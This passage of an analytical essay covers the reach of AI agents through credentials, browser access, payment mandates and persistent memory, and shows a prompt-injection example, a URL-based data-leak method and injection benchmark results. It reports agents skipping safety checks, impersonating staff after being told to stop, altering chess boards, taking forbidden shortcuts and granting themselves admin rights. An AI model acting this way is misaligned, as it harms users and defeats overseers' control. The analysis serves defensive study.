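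The claim in Microsoft's documentation that credential theft is "structurally impossible" under this design seems too strong. According to one passage, the identity service issues a token to the tool's process, but according to another, the tool's code never handles tokens. If a token enters the process, even briefly, code running there might be able to copy it. A legitimate command can also return a password in its output, and the system that removes such secrets before they reach the model is still an internal pilot.

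None of these measures stops an agent from using a valid credential badly. Microsoft had instructed the agent to shut down certain virtual machines after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent matched the situation to an earlier case in its memory where a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead with this one. Mehta and Agarwal therefore describe a rule for production systems under which the agent may read freely, needs a person's approval to change anything, and can't delete. Microsoft is also building a separate guard that would let low-risk changes through after checking the operation, its target and the evidence for it.

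Approval can also expand what the agent can reach. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes two levels of access that customers can choose between, Reader and Privileged. An agent at the Reader level can ask for temporary extra rights when it needs to act. If the user agrees, the operation runs with the user's own credentials, which the system does not keep afterwards. The agent's reachable set therefore includes whatever its users could do and might approve, so the Reader level does not strictly limit the changes it can make.

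To avoid the confused deputy problem, the system uses the role of the person asking to determine which tools, credentials and memories the agent can use. The agent may never widen that person's authority. Access to shared memory must also depend on role, because someone with few rights could otherwise teach the agent a habit that it later follows while working for an administrator.

Microsoft gives no figures for how often such incidents happened or how many the new design has prevented. It reports two gaps that it has since closed. In one, an agent could still take an action blocked in one tool by using another route that skipped the check. In the other, a server that supplied tools to the agent could expand what those tools did after the company had approved them, and the protocol would not reveal the change. An auditor who had checked every permission on the day of approval would then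 have had an outdated graph.

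## Network access and browsing agents

A credential is useful only if the agent can connect to the service that accepts it. The PocketOS agent could delete the database because it had both a token and a connection to Railway. With the network turned off, the agent could not have used the token.

### From no network to the open web

Without a network connection, the agent in the auth.ts example can get no further than Repaired, even if the developer has left both keys on the machine. Shared and Live require a connection to the company's repository and its public server.

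A developer who wants the agent to push code can approve a short list of hosts, the named machines that provide sites and services. Adding the repository's host makes Shared reachable, but it also adds states the developer may not have considered. A code-hosting service usually keeps many customers' repositories under one host name, so an agent that can connect to the company's repository can also connect to a stranger's. The agent would need a credential to upload code there, but the stranger could put one in a file that the agent reads. Anthropic points out that the same push can be routine or a leak depending on where the code lands. Claude Code's classifier therefore adds a soft limit to the network rule by checking whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

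An agent can also read pages from unapproved hosts if the list of approved hosts includes a service that fetches web pages on request, such as a web archive.

Open web access lets an agent reach every site that accepts it as a visitor. There it may be able to create accounts, order goods, publish text and write to people. Web access also means the agent reads text from far more people. A developer can often find out who wrote the files on a machine, but anyone can write a web page or a product review.

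### How a read-only request can leak information

Letting an agent read the web without changing anything on it may seem safe. But a request for a page is also a message to the server that hosts the page, and the agent can put information into it:

1. The agent reads a file that contains the key 7F3K9.
2. It asks an outside server for a page called 7F3K9.
3. The server replies that it has no such page and records the request in its log.

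The server's owner now has the key, even though the agent has not submitted a form or changed a page. The graph can represent this leak only if its states include what outsiders know.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a defence in Chrome's built-in agent. When the model writes a web address, a fixed check allows it only if the address is known and public. This blocks the second step above, because nobody has published a page with that name. In principle, the agent could still leak information through its choice of known pages. Choosing one of 1,024 pages conveys 10 bits, so two visits could reveal a six-digit code. This leak would be much harder to arrange, because the attacker would need 1,024 known pages on a site that Chrome's other checks let the agent visit.

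### Why a developer can't list a browser's actions

A tool for pushing code has one main effect, which its developer can describe in advance. A browser gives the agent only a few actions, such as opening an address, clicking and typing, but their effects depend on the site. A click might open a photograph, cancel a flight or accept a contract. Site owners also add and change buttons without telling the agent's developer.

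In MDP terms, the developer of a browsing agent chooses a short list of actions, but the people who build websites determine most of the transitions, or what those actions lead to. An outsider can learn a lot about a coding agent by inspecting its tools and permission rules, but knowing that a browsing agent can click tells them almost nothing about which states it can reach. Banning clicks would make the browser useless, so the limits have to depend on the site or on what a particular click will do.

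Many of the most consequential actions on websites require logging in. After someone logs in, the site gives the browser a token and treats later requests that carry it as coming from that person. An agent in the same browser can therefore use any account that is still logged in, without knowing the password. These may include the person's email, bank, employer and shopping accounts.

*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) presents this as an advantage for companies. The agent in Chrome Enterprise works under the employee's corporate identity, so it may not export data that the employee may not export. This avoids the confused deputy problem in the payroll example. But an employee's rights usually go far beyond what any single task requires. An agent that has to collect invoices from several billing sites, one of Berschadski's examples, may also have access to the employee's mail.

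An agent can also carry information between sites. Browsers normally stop one site's code from reading another site's data, but an agent has to cross this boundary to read ingredients on a recipe site and add them to a cart at an online shop. With ten accounts open, it could carry information from any account to any other, which makes 10 × 9 = 90 possible routes.

### Limits that browser makers have built

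One way to limit a browsing agent is to keep it logged out of the user's accounts. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, launched in 2025 with a logged-out mode for its agent. An agent in such a mode can still read public pages, but it can't reach the user's accounts unless it finds a way to log in. It also can't do much of the work people want a browsing agent to do, such as checking an order.

Google's design keeps the identities but restricts which sites the agent can reach. Parker describes two sets of origins for each task, where an origin is roughly a single site. The agent may read content from read-only origins, and it may also click and type on read-writable ones. A separate program decides which origins are relevant to the task, without seeing any untrusted web content. Chrome does not show the agent content from any other origin, including advertisements embedded in a page it is reading.

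This removes many of the 90 routes. If the task involves three of the ten sites and the agent may write to only one, it can carry information along only two routes, from each of the other two sites to that one. The simpler first version tracked only the set of sites the agent could both read and write. If all three sites were in that set, there would be six routes.

Chrome also uses a second model, the User Alignment Critic, to review each action that the main model proposes. The critic can veto an action that doesn't serve the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but not the page content, so an attacker can't address it directly from a web page. However, some manipulation is harder to detect without the page content. For example, if a fake review leads the agent to choose a worse T-shirt, the critic may approve adding it to the cart because the user asked to buy a T-shirt.

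The table sorts Chrome's main limits by what enforces them.

| Limit | What decides | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The model can write only known, public addresses | A fixed check | Hard |
| The agent can open new sites only if they are relevant to the task | A model | Soft |
| The agent needs consent to open banking, medical and other sensitive sites | A fixed list triggers the prompt; the user decides | Soft |
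| The agent needs consent to sign in with a saved password, which the model never sees | The user | Soft |
| The agent should pause before purchases, payments and messages | The system must recognise the action; the user then decides or takes over | Soft |

For the last of these, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause". Eight months later, Berschadski describes Chrome as enforcing human approval before any high-stakes action, and gives contracts, financial transactions and mass emails as examples. Google may have strengthened the check in the meantime. Even so, a browser can enforce approval for a purchase only if something first recognises that clicking a particular button will make a purchase.

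Approval steps also depend on the user's attention. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, but people may be better at rejecting bad purchases. A request to spend $80 at a named shop is easier to judge than a shell command, and someone who sees few such requests is less likely to approve them out of habit.

### Prompt injection

These limits matter most when someone else is trying to control the agent. Prompt injection means placing text where an agent will read it in order to change what the agent does. For example, an attacker could write a product review that tells any AI agent reading it to send the customer's order history to a certain address. Parker calls prompt injection the main new threat to browsers with agents, and mentions unwanted payments and leaks of private data as possible results.

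The attack is possible because the model receives the user's request and the content of web pages in the same prompt. Developers train models to prioritize the user's instructions, but this training doesn't guarantee that they will. Someone who writes a review doesn't have permission to open a customer's mailbox, but the customer's agent may. A successful injection therefore turns the agent into a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

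A prompt injection makes an agent more likely to take an action that the attacker prefers and that was already available, but does not by itself make any new state reachable. The power-seeking theorems are of limited use for analysing such attacks because they count the goals that favour an action, and an action that almost no randomly chosen goal would favour is still dangerous if an attacker wants it. Pruning the states an agent can reach protects against both power-seeking and injection, because an agent that cannot reach a mailbox cannot leak its contents, regardless of who chose the goal.

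### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested how often such attacks succeed against coding agents with access to outside content, including web pages. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation and published the results when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. The testers prepared 72 scenarios, which they did not show to Anthropic, and ran each ten times. They counted an attack as successful if it would have led to irreversible actions that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

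| Model and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Full Access | 19.03% |

Each setting involved 720 attempts per model, so the Codex figures correspond to 42 successful attacks under Auto-review and 137 under Full Access. The reviewer may not account for the whole reduction of about 70%, because Full Access also removes Codex's sandbox. The Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without auto mode, which left it almost no room to improve the results. This evaluation is therefore weak evidence that auto mode's own checks work. Those checks include the classifier and a scan of incoming content for hidden instructions.

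The result of zero also calls for some caution, because ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent attacks. If we count scenarios instead, zero successes in 72 is statistically compatible with up to about 4% of similar scenarios working.

The comparison between companies is harder to interpret. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. This could have made the attacks more effective against Claude models than against OpenAI's, but Anthropic may have fixed the older model's weaknesses in its successors. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning effort and the Claude models at a lower setting. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledged that the new version could change them.

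The evaluation's most important limit for browsing agents is that it tested both products through a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without the safeguards in the two companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic says the results mainly measure the underlying models. OpenAI's models were more vulnerable when they operated a browser through screenshots than when they received text from tools, so the missing safeguards could matter most for browsing.

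A fixed set of attacks also can't show what happens when attackers study a defence and adapt. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic improved the classifier in response. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Determined testers could still get past it, but 7% is not an estimate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed these attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

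Researchers have criticised other tests of prompt injection as unrealistic. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) object that many give the attacker too much power or consider only a single step. *BrowseSafe* (2025) adds that existing benchmarks consist mainly of one-line attacks and often lack harmless distracting elements. A detector that does well on such a benchmark may therefore miss attacks on real, cluttered pages.

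### Websites that block agents

Website owners can also restrict agents if they can recognise them. Many sites have a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated visitors, identified by name, may fetch. Compliance is voluntary, and a visitor without a distinct name is hard to exclude. Manic (2026) notes in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that Amazon could not use robots.txt to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant, because there was no agent name to list.

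A browser also sends each site a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the browser. A site can refuse requests whose string identifies an AI agent, but the browser's maker decides what the string contains. This was central to a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity over Comet, Perplexity's browser. Comet's agent can shop in a customer's Amazon account, and Perplexity chose not to identify it as an agent.

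In an October 2025 cease-and-desist letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) wrote that Perplexity had agreed to keep agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies reached terms, but later changed course. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and it alleges in its lawsuit that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded the barrier. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the agent's string to get around the block.

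Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon's store while the case continued. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit put this order on hold, then cancelled it on 4 August.

The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the customer's machine and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Those servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) concluded for the court that the customer accesses the store and that the agent is "a tool, not a person". He added that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

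The court limited its decision to the facts before it. It left open whether a company with more control over its agent could be the one gaining access, and whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws. Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left this ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate conditions its customers have agreed to. It also reports that the next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, which it accused of misleading the appeals court.

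Amazon objected that Meta's Muse agent does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them, a setup similar to Microsoft's credential broker. This would address password theft but not Amazon's wish to decide which agents may use its store.

A technical block can stop agents that Amazon recognises from reaching its store. Terms of service leave the store reachable, and work only if the threat of legal action persuades people to keep their agents away. Amazon also sells its own AI shopping agents, so its restrictions may protect its business as well as its customers.

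### Whether the web favours keeping options open

An agent on the web can reach an enormous number of states, but the power-seeking theorems apply only when some actions leave many more options than others. Most steps in a browser leave about the same options, because the agent can usually go back or enter a new address. Opening one page instead of another does little more than delay it, so if the agent barely discounts the future, such pages all have almost the same POWER.

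Signing in to an account is often no different. An agent that can sign in now can usually do so later, and can sign out again, so neither choice closes off the other. If the accounts are already open when the task begins, the agent has even less to acquire. An agent with a logged-in browser is like the agent with broad permissions in the earlier illustration, for which taking another credential was rarely worthwhile.

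The asymmetry appears at steps the agent can't undo. If a user ends the session, or a site closes the account the agent works through, the agent loses many options at once, so a defender of the theorems can argue that avoiding this would serve most goals. For example, concealing that a visitor is an agent preserves access to a shop. In Comet's case, though, Perplexity chose the concealment, and its commercial interests explain that choice without any assumption about the agent's goals.

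Counting pages would exaggerate this asymmetry. There are billions of pages and only one way to end the session, so if each page had an independent random reward, ending the session would almost never be the best option. Thorstad's Dreamland objection applies, because most pages differ in ways irrelevant to any goal the agent is likely to have. Counting the different purchases, messages and account changes the agent could make would be more informative and would give a much smaller number.

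The web also fits the formal conditions less well than a sandboxed coding task does. The agent sees a page rather than the full state of the server behind it, and prices, stock and other people's actions change unpredictably. This irregularity can break the exact match between sets of options that Turner and colleagues require. Tarsney's simplest result applies more easily, because it allows for chance and requires only that one position offer every option another does, plus more. An agent whose session is still open roughly meets this condition compared with one whose session has ended, provided it can end the session itself. The theorems therefore give some reason to expect a browsing agent to avoid being shut out, but little reason to expect it to accumulate access as it moves from page to page.

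## Payment ability and persistent memory

A browsing agent gains little lasting benefit from moving between pages, because it can usually return to the same pages later. But it can acquire money or memory in one step and use it many steps later, or in another session.

### One purchase through AP2

An agent that spends money needs a way to show sellers that its user agreed to the purchase. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this purpose in September 2025. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, work on the standard will continue at the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes authentication standards.

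AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may do. A checkout mandate covers the items and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the company that supplies the means of payment. Either mandate can be open, setting conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, authorising one particular purchase.

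The example in AP2's *Payment Mandate* is a purchase for $199 under a limit of $200. The item is a pair of gold sneakers. If the user is away when the agent buys them, the purchase follows the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate for one pair from one named shop, and an open payment mandate for up to $200 to the same shop. In the example, both expire after an hour.
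2. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in a banking app, shows these terms to the user. The user approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them. The mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use them.
3. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a description of it with the price of $199.
4. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate with its own key. Both contain a code computed from the shop's description, which ties them to this cart.
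5. The credential provider checks the payment mandates against the user's limits and issues a token for the payment.
6. The shop checks the cart against the user's conditions and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart.
7. The shop and the processor send signed receipts.

If the user is present, the agent can skip the open mandates. The user then sees the finished cart and approves it directly.

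AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker. The trusted surface must not use a language model, and anyone who checks a mandate must use ordinary fixed code. Within the protocol, the agent therefore cannot exceed the price limit. If the shoes cost $201 and the limit is lower, the credential provider will refuse the payment regardless of what the agent writes.

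An open mandate can contain several kinds of limit:

| Limit | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Amount range | A single payment above the maximum |
| Allowed payees | Payments to anyone else |
| Items and quantities | A cart with anything else in it |
| Dates | Payments outside a set period |
| Recurrence | Payments more often than, say, once a month, or more than twelve in total |
| Budget | Repeated payments that add up to more than, say, $1,000 |

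These limits protect the user only if the mandate includes them. The agent drafts the mandate, so a user who approves it without reading it could authorise far more than the task needs. However, AP2 lets the merchant or credential provider call the user back to approve the final purchase.

The protocol also forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate unless its previous attempt failed. The agent is responsible for following this rule, so an agent that broke it might buy the shoes twice if nobody else kept count. The budget limit is stronger in this respect because whoever checks it has to keep a running total.

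### Allowances and accounts that can grow

An agent with a fixed allowance has fewer options after every purchase, while one whose account can also receive money may gain options. Suppose an agent has $100, and four things are for sale: an advertisement for $40, server time for $50, a software licence for $60 and a dataset for $150. There are 16 possible combinations, including buying nothing.

With a fixed allowance, the agent can afford six of the 16 combinations and can never afford the dataset. If the money is instead in an account, and the agent can buy stock for $40 and sell it for $50, each round of trading adds $10.

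| Situation | Money left | Combinations the agent can still end up with |
|---|---|---|
| Start, in either case | $100 | 6 without trading |
| Allowance, after buying the advertisement | $60 | 3 |
| Account, after 5 rounds of trading | $150 | 9 without more trading |
| Account, after 20 rounds of trading | $300 | 16 |

An agent with an allowance keeps its options open by not spending, which is usually harmless. If the allowance expires after an hour, the agent can't save it for long. An agent with an account gets more options by trading, which is the kind of resource acquisition that worries people about power-seeking. If the 16 combinations have independent random rewards and the agent does not discount the future, the best one costs more than $100 with probability 10/16. Discounting weakens the incentive to trade. At a discount factor of 0.9 per round, a combination that takes 20 rounds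 to afford is worth only 12% of what it would be worth immediately.

A monthly allowance lies between the two. It refills, but the user can stop unspent money from carrying over. The agent might still store value by buying gift cards or cryptocurrency, unless the mandate restricts what it can buy or whom it can pay.

A careless change to an agent's allowance can also let it spend more than intended. Dakota, whose payment software lets agents spend under mandates, says that in its earlier design, customers had to cancel a mandate and create a new one to change its limit, which reset the record of past spending. If an agent had spent 9,000 of a monthly limit of 10,000 and the customer raised the limit to 20,000, the agent could spend another 20,000 that month, although the customer probably expected it to have 11,000 left. Dakota now lets customers amend a mandate without resetting the total.

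Stein found that the number of public packages of agent tools that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The number of public agent tools of all kinds grew at about the same rate, from roughly 4,900 to 177,000, so payment tools have probably not become much more common relative to other tools. Stein also found a trend towards tools that pay directly in cryptocurrency, whose payments are harder to reverse.

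### Businesses run by AI agents

Several experiments have given agents businesses that handle real money. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which Anthropic describes as an AI safety evaluation company, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Willison's *Project Vend* reports that the agent was instructed to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

The first version of this agent, called Claudius, lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and more locations, in which most of the weekly losses disappeared. Claudius could now collect money from customers by creating payment links, but it still could not pay for anything itself, a restriction meant to ensure that it always checked with a person before making a purchase.

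Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to impose financial discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. However, Seymour tripled refunds and doubled store credit, which also cost the shop revenue. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Both agents used the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many of the same blind spots. This is a reason to be cautious about using one agent to approve another's spending.

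Customers could also exploit the agents' helpfulness. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that a similar vending machine went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock.

Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The café's agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and handles almost everything except making and serving the coffee. AP (2026) reported in May that the café had made over $5,700 in sales since opening in mid-April but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* lists 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves among the café's purchases.

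The latest results are no better. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported on 12 November that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in.

These experiments offer little evidence that an agent with a bank account will soon accumulate resources. Larger balances are in Mona's reachable set, but reaching them takes commercial skill that the agent hasn't shown. Still, a café with so few sales might also fail under a human manager, and Andon Labs says it runs the café to learn how agents fail, not to make money. A more capable agent could do better with the same account and permissions.

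### Legal identity and merchant rules

An AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't own a company or be a party to a contract. Banks also have to identify the person or company that opens an account. In the experiments, Andon Labs supplied the legal identity:

- The company signed the lease for the café and then handed the premises to Mona, according to lukaspetersson, in *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*.
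- Luna, the agent that runs the San Francisco store, hired two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is formally their employer and guarantees their pay.
- When Luna recommended dismissing a worker, people reviewed the decision and carried it out, as reported by Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*.

Legal rules therefore restrict an agent's permissions more than its authority. Luna can't employ anyone, but it can choose who works in the store if Andon Labs accepts its choices. The legal requirement still matters because it gives a person the chance to refuse. In Project Vend, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It gave up after another employee pointed out that it wasn't allowed to hire anyone.

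An agent can also pretend to be a person where nobody checks its identity. PYMNTS reports that Mona emailed alcohol licensing officials under an Andon Labs employee's name because it reasoned that they would reply faster to a human. After being told to stop, it did the same under another employee's name.

Merchants add rules of their own. If a business and a shopping platform both use AP2, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) requires the business to reject any checkout without a signed mandate. The rule excludes an agent that has a card number but no proof of the user's consent. It doesn't apply to shops that don't use AP2, where an agent might be able to type the card number into an ordinary payment page. Some of those shops may try to exclude agents, as Amazon does.

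### What an agent remembers

During a session, an agent's memory is mainly its prompt. The next session normally starts with a new prompt, so anything the agent needs from the earlier session must be stored elsewhere.

Claude Code reads a text file called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session. The file usually sits in the project folder and contains instructions, such as how to run the tests. Anyone who can edit the project can change the file, and so can the agent unless something prevents it. Users can keep another CLAUDE.md in their home folder that applies to all their projects.

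Several users share the memory of Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, subject to the limits on each user's role described earlier. The memory includes notes the agent has saved and cases it has handled. Users can also change the memory indirectly by teaching the agent habits.

Claudius began with a note-taking tool, and in the second phase Anthropic added a customer database, reminders and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. The business improved, but Anthropic also changed the model and the instructions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the added memory.

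### How resets shorten plans

Stein notes that an agent's ability to pursue long-term goals depends on its memory and its model, not on its tools. An agent that loses its memory after each session may be unable to finish a plan that takes several sessions.

We can estimate the effect with a simple model. Suppose the session has a 1 in 50 chance of ending at each step, so that an average session lasts 50 steps. When a session ends, notes preserve the agent's plan with probability q. Otherwise the plan fails and earns nothing. The chance that the plan survives any one step is then

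1 − (1 − q)/50

The plan's chance of surviving each step has the same effect as a discount factor, because the agent is less likely to reach rewards further in the future. Without notes, this chance is 0.98. If notes save the plan nine times out of ten when it would otherwise be lost, the chance rises to 0.998, and the average number of steps before the plan fails rises from 50 to 500.

The earlier example with 20 end states shows how this could affect an agent's choices. Suppose the five end states that don't need the credential are available immediately, but the other 15 take 20 steps to reach. The agent does not otherwise discount the future, and all rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. The credential is then worth taking for a fraction 0.75 × γ¹⁰⁰ of goals, where γ is the chance that the plan survives each step.

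| Chance that notes preserve the plan | Average steps before it fails | Goals for which the credential is worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 500 | 61% |
| 99% | 5,000 | 74% |
| 100% | No limit | 75% |

In this example, the notes make distant end states worth pursuing for more goals, without adding any end states or permissions. Turner and colleagues' shutdown result is strongest when an agent barely discounts the future, so good notes also bring an agent closer to that condition.

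A real reset may be less effective than a reset in the model, because it clears the agent's memory but leaves the rest of the world unchanged. In its next session, the agent can find half-finished code in a project folder and continue from there. Even without such clues, an agent with the same instructions might come up with the same plan again. A developer who wants to rule out plans that span several sessions would also have to restore the files and cancel any jobs the agent had scheduled, which would often mean throwing away useful work.

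### Measured effects of memory

Song and colleagues measured how short-term memory changes an agent's empowerment, or how much its actions affect its future. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods. When they let the agent see its last three steps instead of none, its estimated empowerment rose from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits.

The current position of the disks is enough to work out the best move, so a perfect player would not need this memory. The memory may have helped the agent notice that it kept returning to earlier positions. Reasoning mattered more in the same puzzle. Without instructions to reason step by step, empowerment fell from 0.29 to 0.09 bits.

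Memory made a larger difference in the login test described earlier. GPT-4o logged in on most runs when it had one previous step in memory, but failed without memory. It had to carry a password from one page to another, which is difficult without a record of the first page. Both experiments support the idea that memory expands what an agent can achieve, but they varied memory only within a single run, so they don't measure the effect of notes that last for weeks.

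### Shared memory and false entries

A shared memory lets agents continue one another's work, and it also gives each agent some influence over the others. If an agent without access to a server writes "restart the server every night" in a shared file, and an agent with access follows the note, the first agent has gained authority over the server without gaining any permission.

A false entry can do more damage in memory than on a web page, because the agent may read it again in every session, even if the person who planted it had access only once. Suppose an entry has a 1% chance of misleading an agent each time it is read. If the chances are independent, it has a 63% chance of misleading an agent at least once in 100 sessions. Ten agents that each read it once a day would reach 100 sessions in ten days.

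Project Vend shows how easily people can plant false beliefs and habits in an agent. Staff persuaded Claudius to end all its messages with a particular emoji. During a vote to name the chief executive, one employee claimed without evidence that an entire department supported the name "Big Dawg". After someone suggested changing it to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive. The experimenters had to give the position back to Seymour.

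A memory entry can also be harmful even if nobody planted it. Azure SRE Agent relied on an earlier case in its memory when it shut down a virtual machine without finishing its safety checks. The record of that case may have been accurate, but it did not justify leaving the checks unfinished.

### Memory of corrections and limits

Resets can also erase information that makes an agent safer. A user who has told an agent not to contact a customer, or not to access a certain database, would have to repeat the instruction every session.

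*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the worker Luna dismissed at the San Francisco store had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a policy on lateness but forgot about it, and someone had to remind it. A similar lapse might also explain why Mona impersonated a second employee after being told to stop, or Mona may have remembered the instruction and disregarded it.

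Deleting all of an agent's memory is therefore not always the safest choice. It makes long plans harder to carry out, but it also removes corrections that would have prevented some bad plans. It is better to store limits separately from the agent's notes, where the agent can't edit them. AP2's budget works this way, because the running total doesn't depend on what the agent remembers. If a user writes the same limit in CLAUDE.md, it will persist between sessions, but the agent could ignore it or, if it has permission to edit the file, delete it.

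## What agents have done when more was reachable than intended

An agent might delete a limit from its CLAUDE.md file because the limit blocks its current task, because wider access would help with many tasks, or because it aims to keep its access whatever people decide. The edit looks the same in each case. Accounts of agents that "escape" or "seek power" often run these cases together, although different evidence would identify each one:

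| Finding | What the agent does with a key it has found | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Overreach to finish a task | Uses the key for the assigned job, then stops | It leaves the key alone when the permitted route works |
| Gathering general resources | Saves the key in case a later job needs it | It takes the key even though the current job does not require it |
| Seeking lasting power | Makes a second key so that people can't easily remove its access | It protects its access after the job ends and against people's wishes |

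If an agent can reach its goal only through a forbidden action, that goal alone can explain the overreach. The power-seeking theorems concern options that serve most goals, so agents that gather resources or protect their access when their task doesn't require it would support the theorems more strongly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) discusses a chess experiment under the heading of power-seeking. Agents playing against a strong chess program sometimes altered the board, especially if the prompt said that they could not win by normal play. Their assigned goal of winning can explain this overreach.

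### Forbidden shortcuts

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven tasks, each with an official route and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud provider is about to slow a company's services because the budget has run short. The agent can scale the services down and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In nearly all cases, a fixed program detected the shortcut from the state of the files and services, so the count of shortcuts taken barely depends on how anyone interprets the agent's motives.

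The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Each condition in the table covers 210 runs.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with the task described as critical | 4 |
| The same, with existential stakes added | 3 |
| Policy on the shortcut left vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless for the task | 1 |
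| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Telling the agents that the task was critical made no difference, but blocking the official route raised the rate from 2% to 18%. In the graph, this removed the permitted path to the goal and left the forbidden one in place. A developer who tightens an agent's permissions can accidentally create the same situation.

A check of the 86 cases found that 83 were shortcuts for completing the assigned task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. When GPT-5.5 found the official route blocked in the budget task, it reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

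Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also reran the blocked condition with the Gemini models, which took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 when the agents had an approved way to report that they were stuck, and a reminder of the policy worked equally well. There were few runs, but the results suggest that agents need an acceptable way to fail as well as prohibitions.

### Privileges and resources beyond the task

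Some agents take more access than a task requires, even when nothing blocks them from completing it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) describes tests in which an agent could complete each task with any of several tools with different privileges. Many leading models chose a more privileged tool than they needed, or switched to one after a temporary failure. Further training made this much less common. An agent might choose a more privileged tool because it is more likely to work, so the choice alone doesn't show that the agent wanted the privileges for later.

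In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested whether agents would acquire access that could be useful later. They put seven models in charge of a sandboxed Linux machine and gave them ten jobs in a row. One job was to create an account that could only read log files. An agent that also gave itself permanent administrator rights would count as seeking power. Across 2,800 jobs, a judging model flagged 51 cases and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them, or 1.4% of all jobs. Estimates for individual models ranged from 0% to 5.6%.

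Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, often starting jobs from a visible queue before anyone had assigned them. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to hallucination. Across all models, the rate was 8.7% on jobs that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% on jobs of five or fewer, which suggests that agents overstep more when they are struggling. The total may be too low, because the experimenters tuned the judge to ignore unnecessary administrator commands where these are standard practice. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* measures behaviour similar to what the judge ignored.

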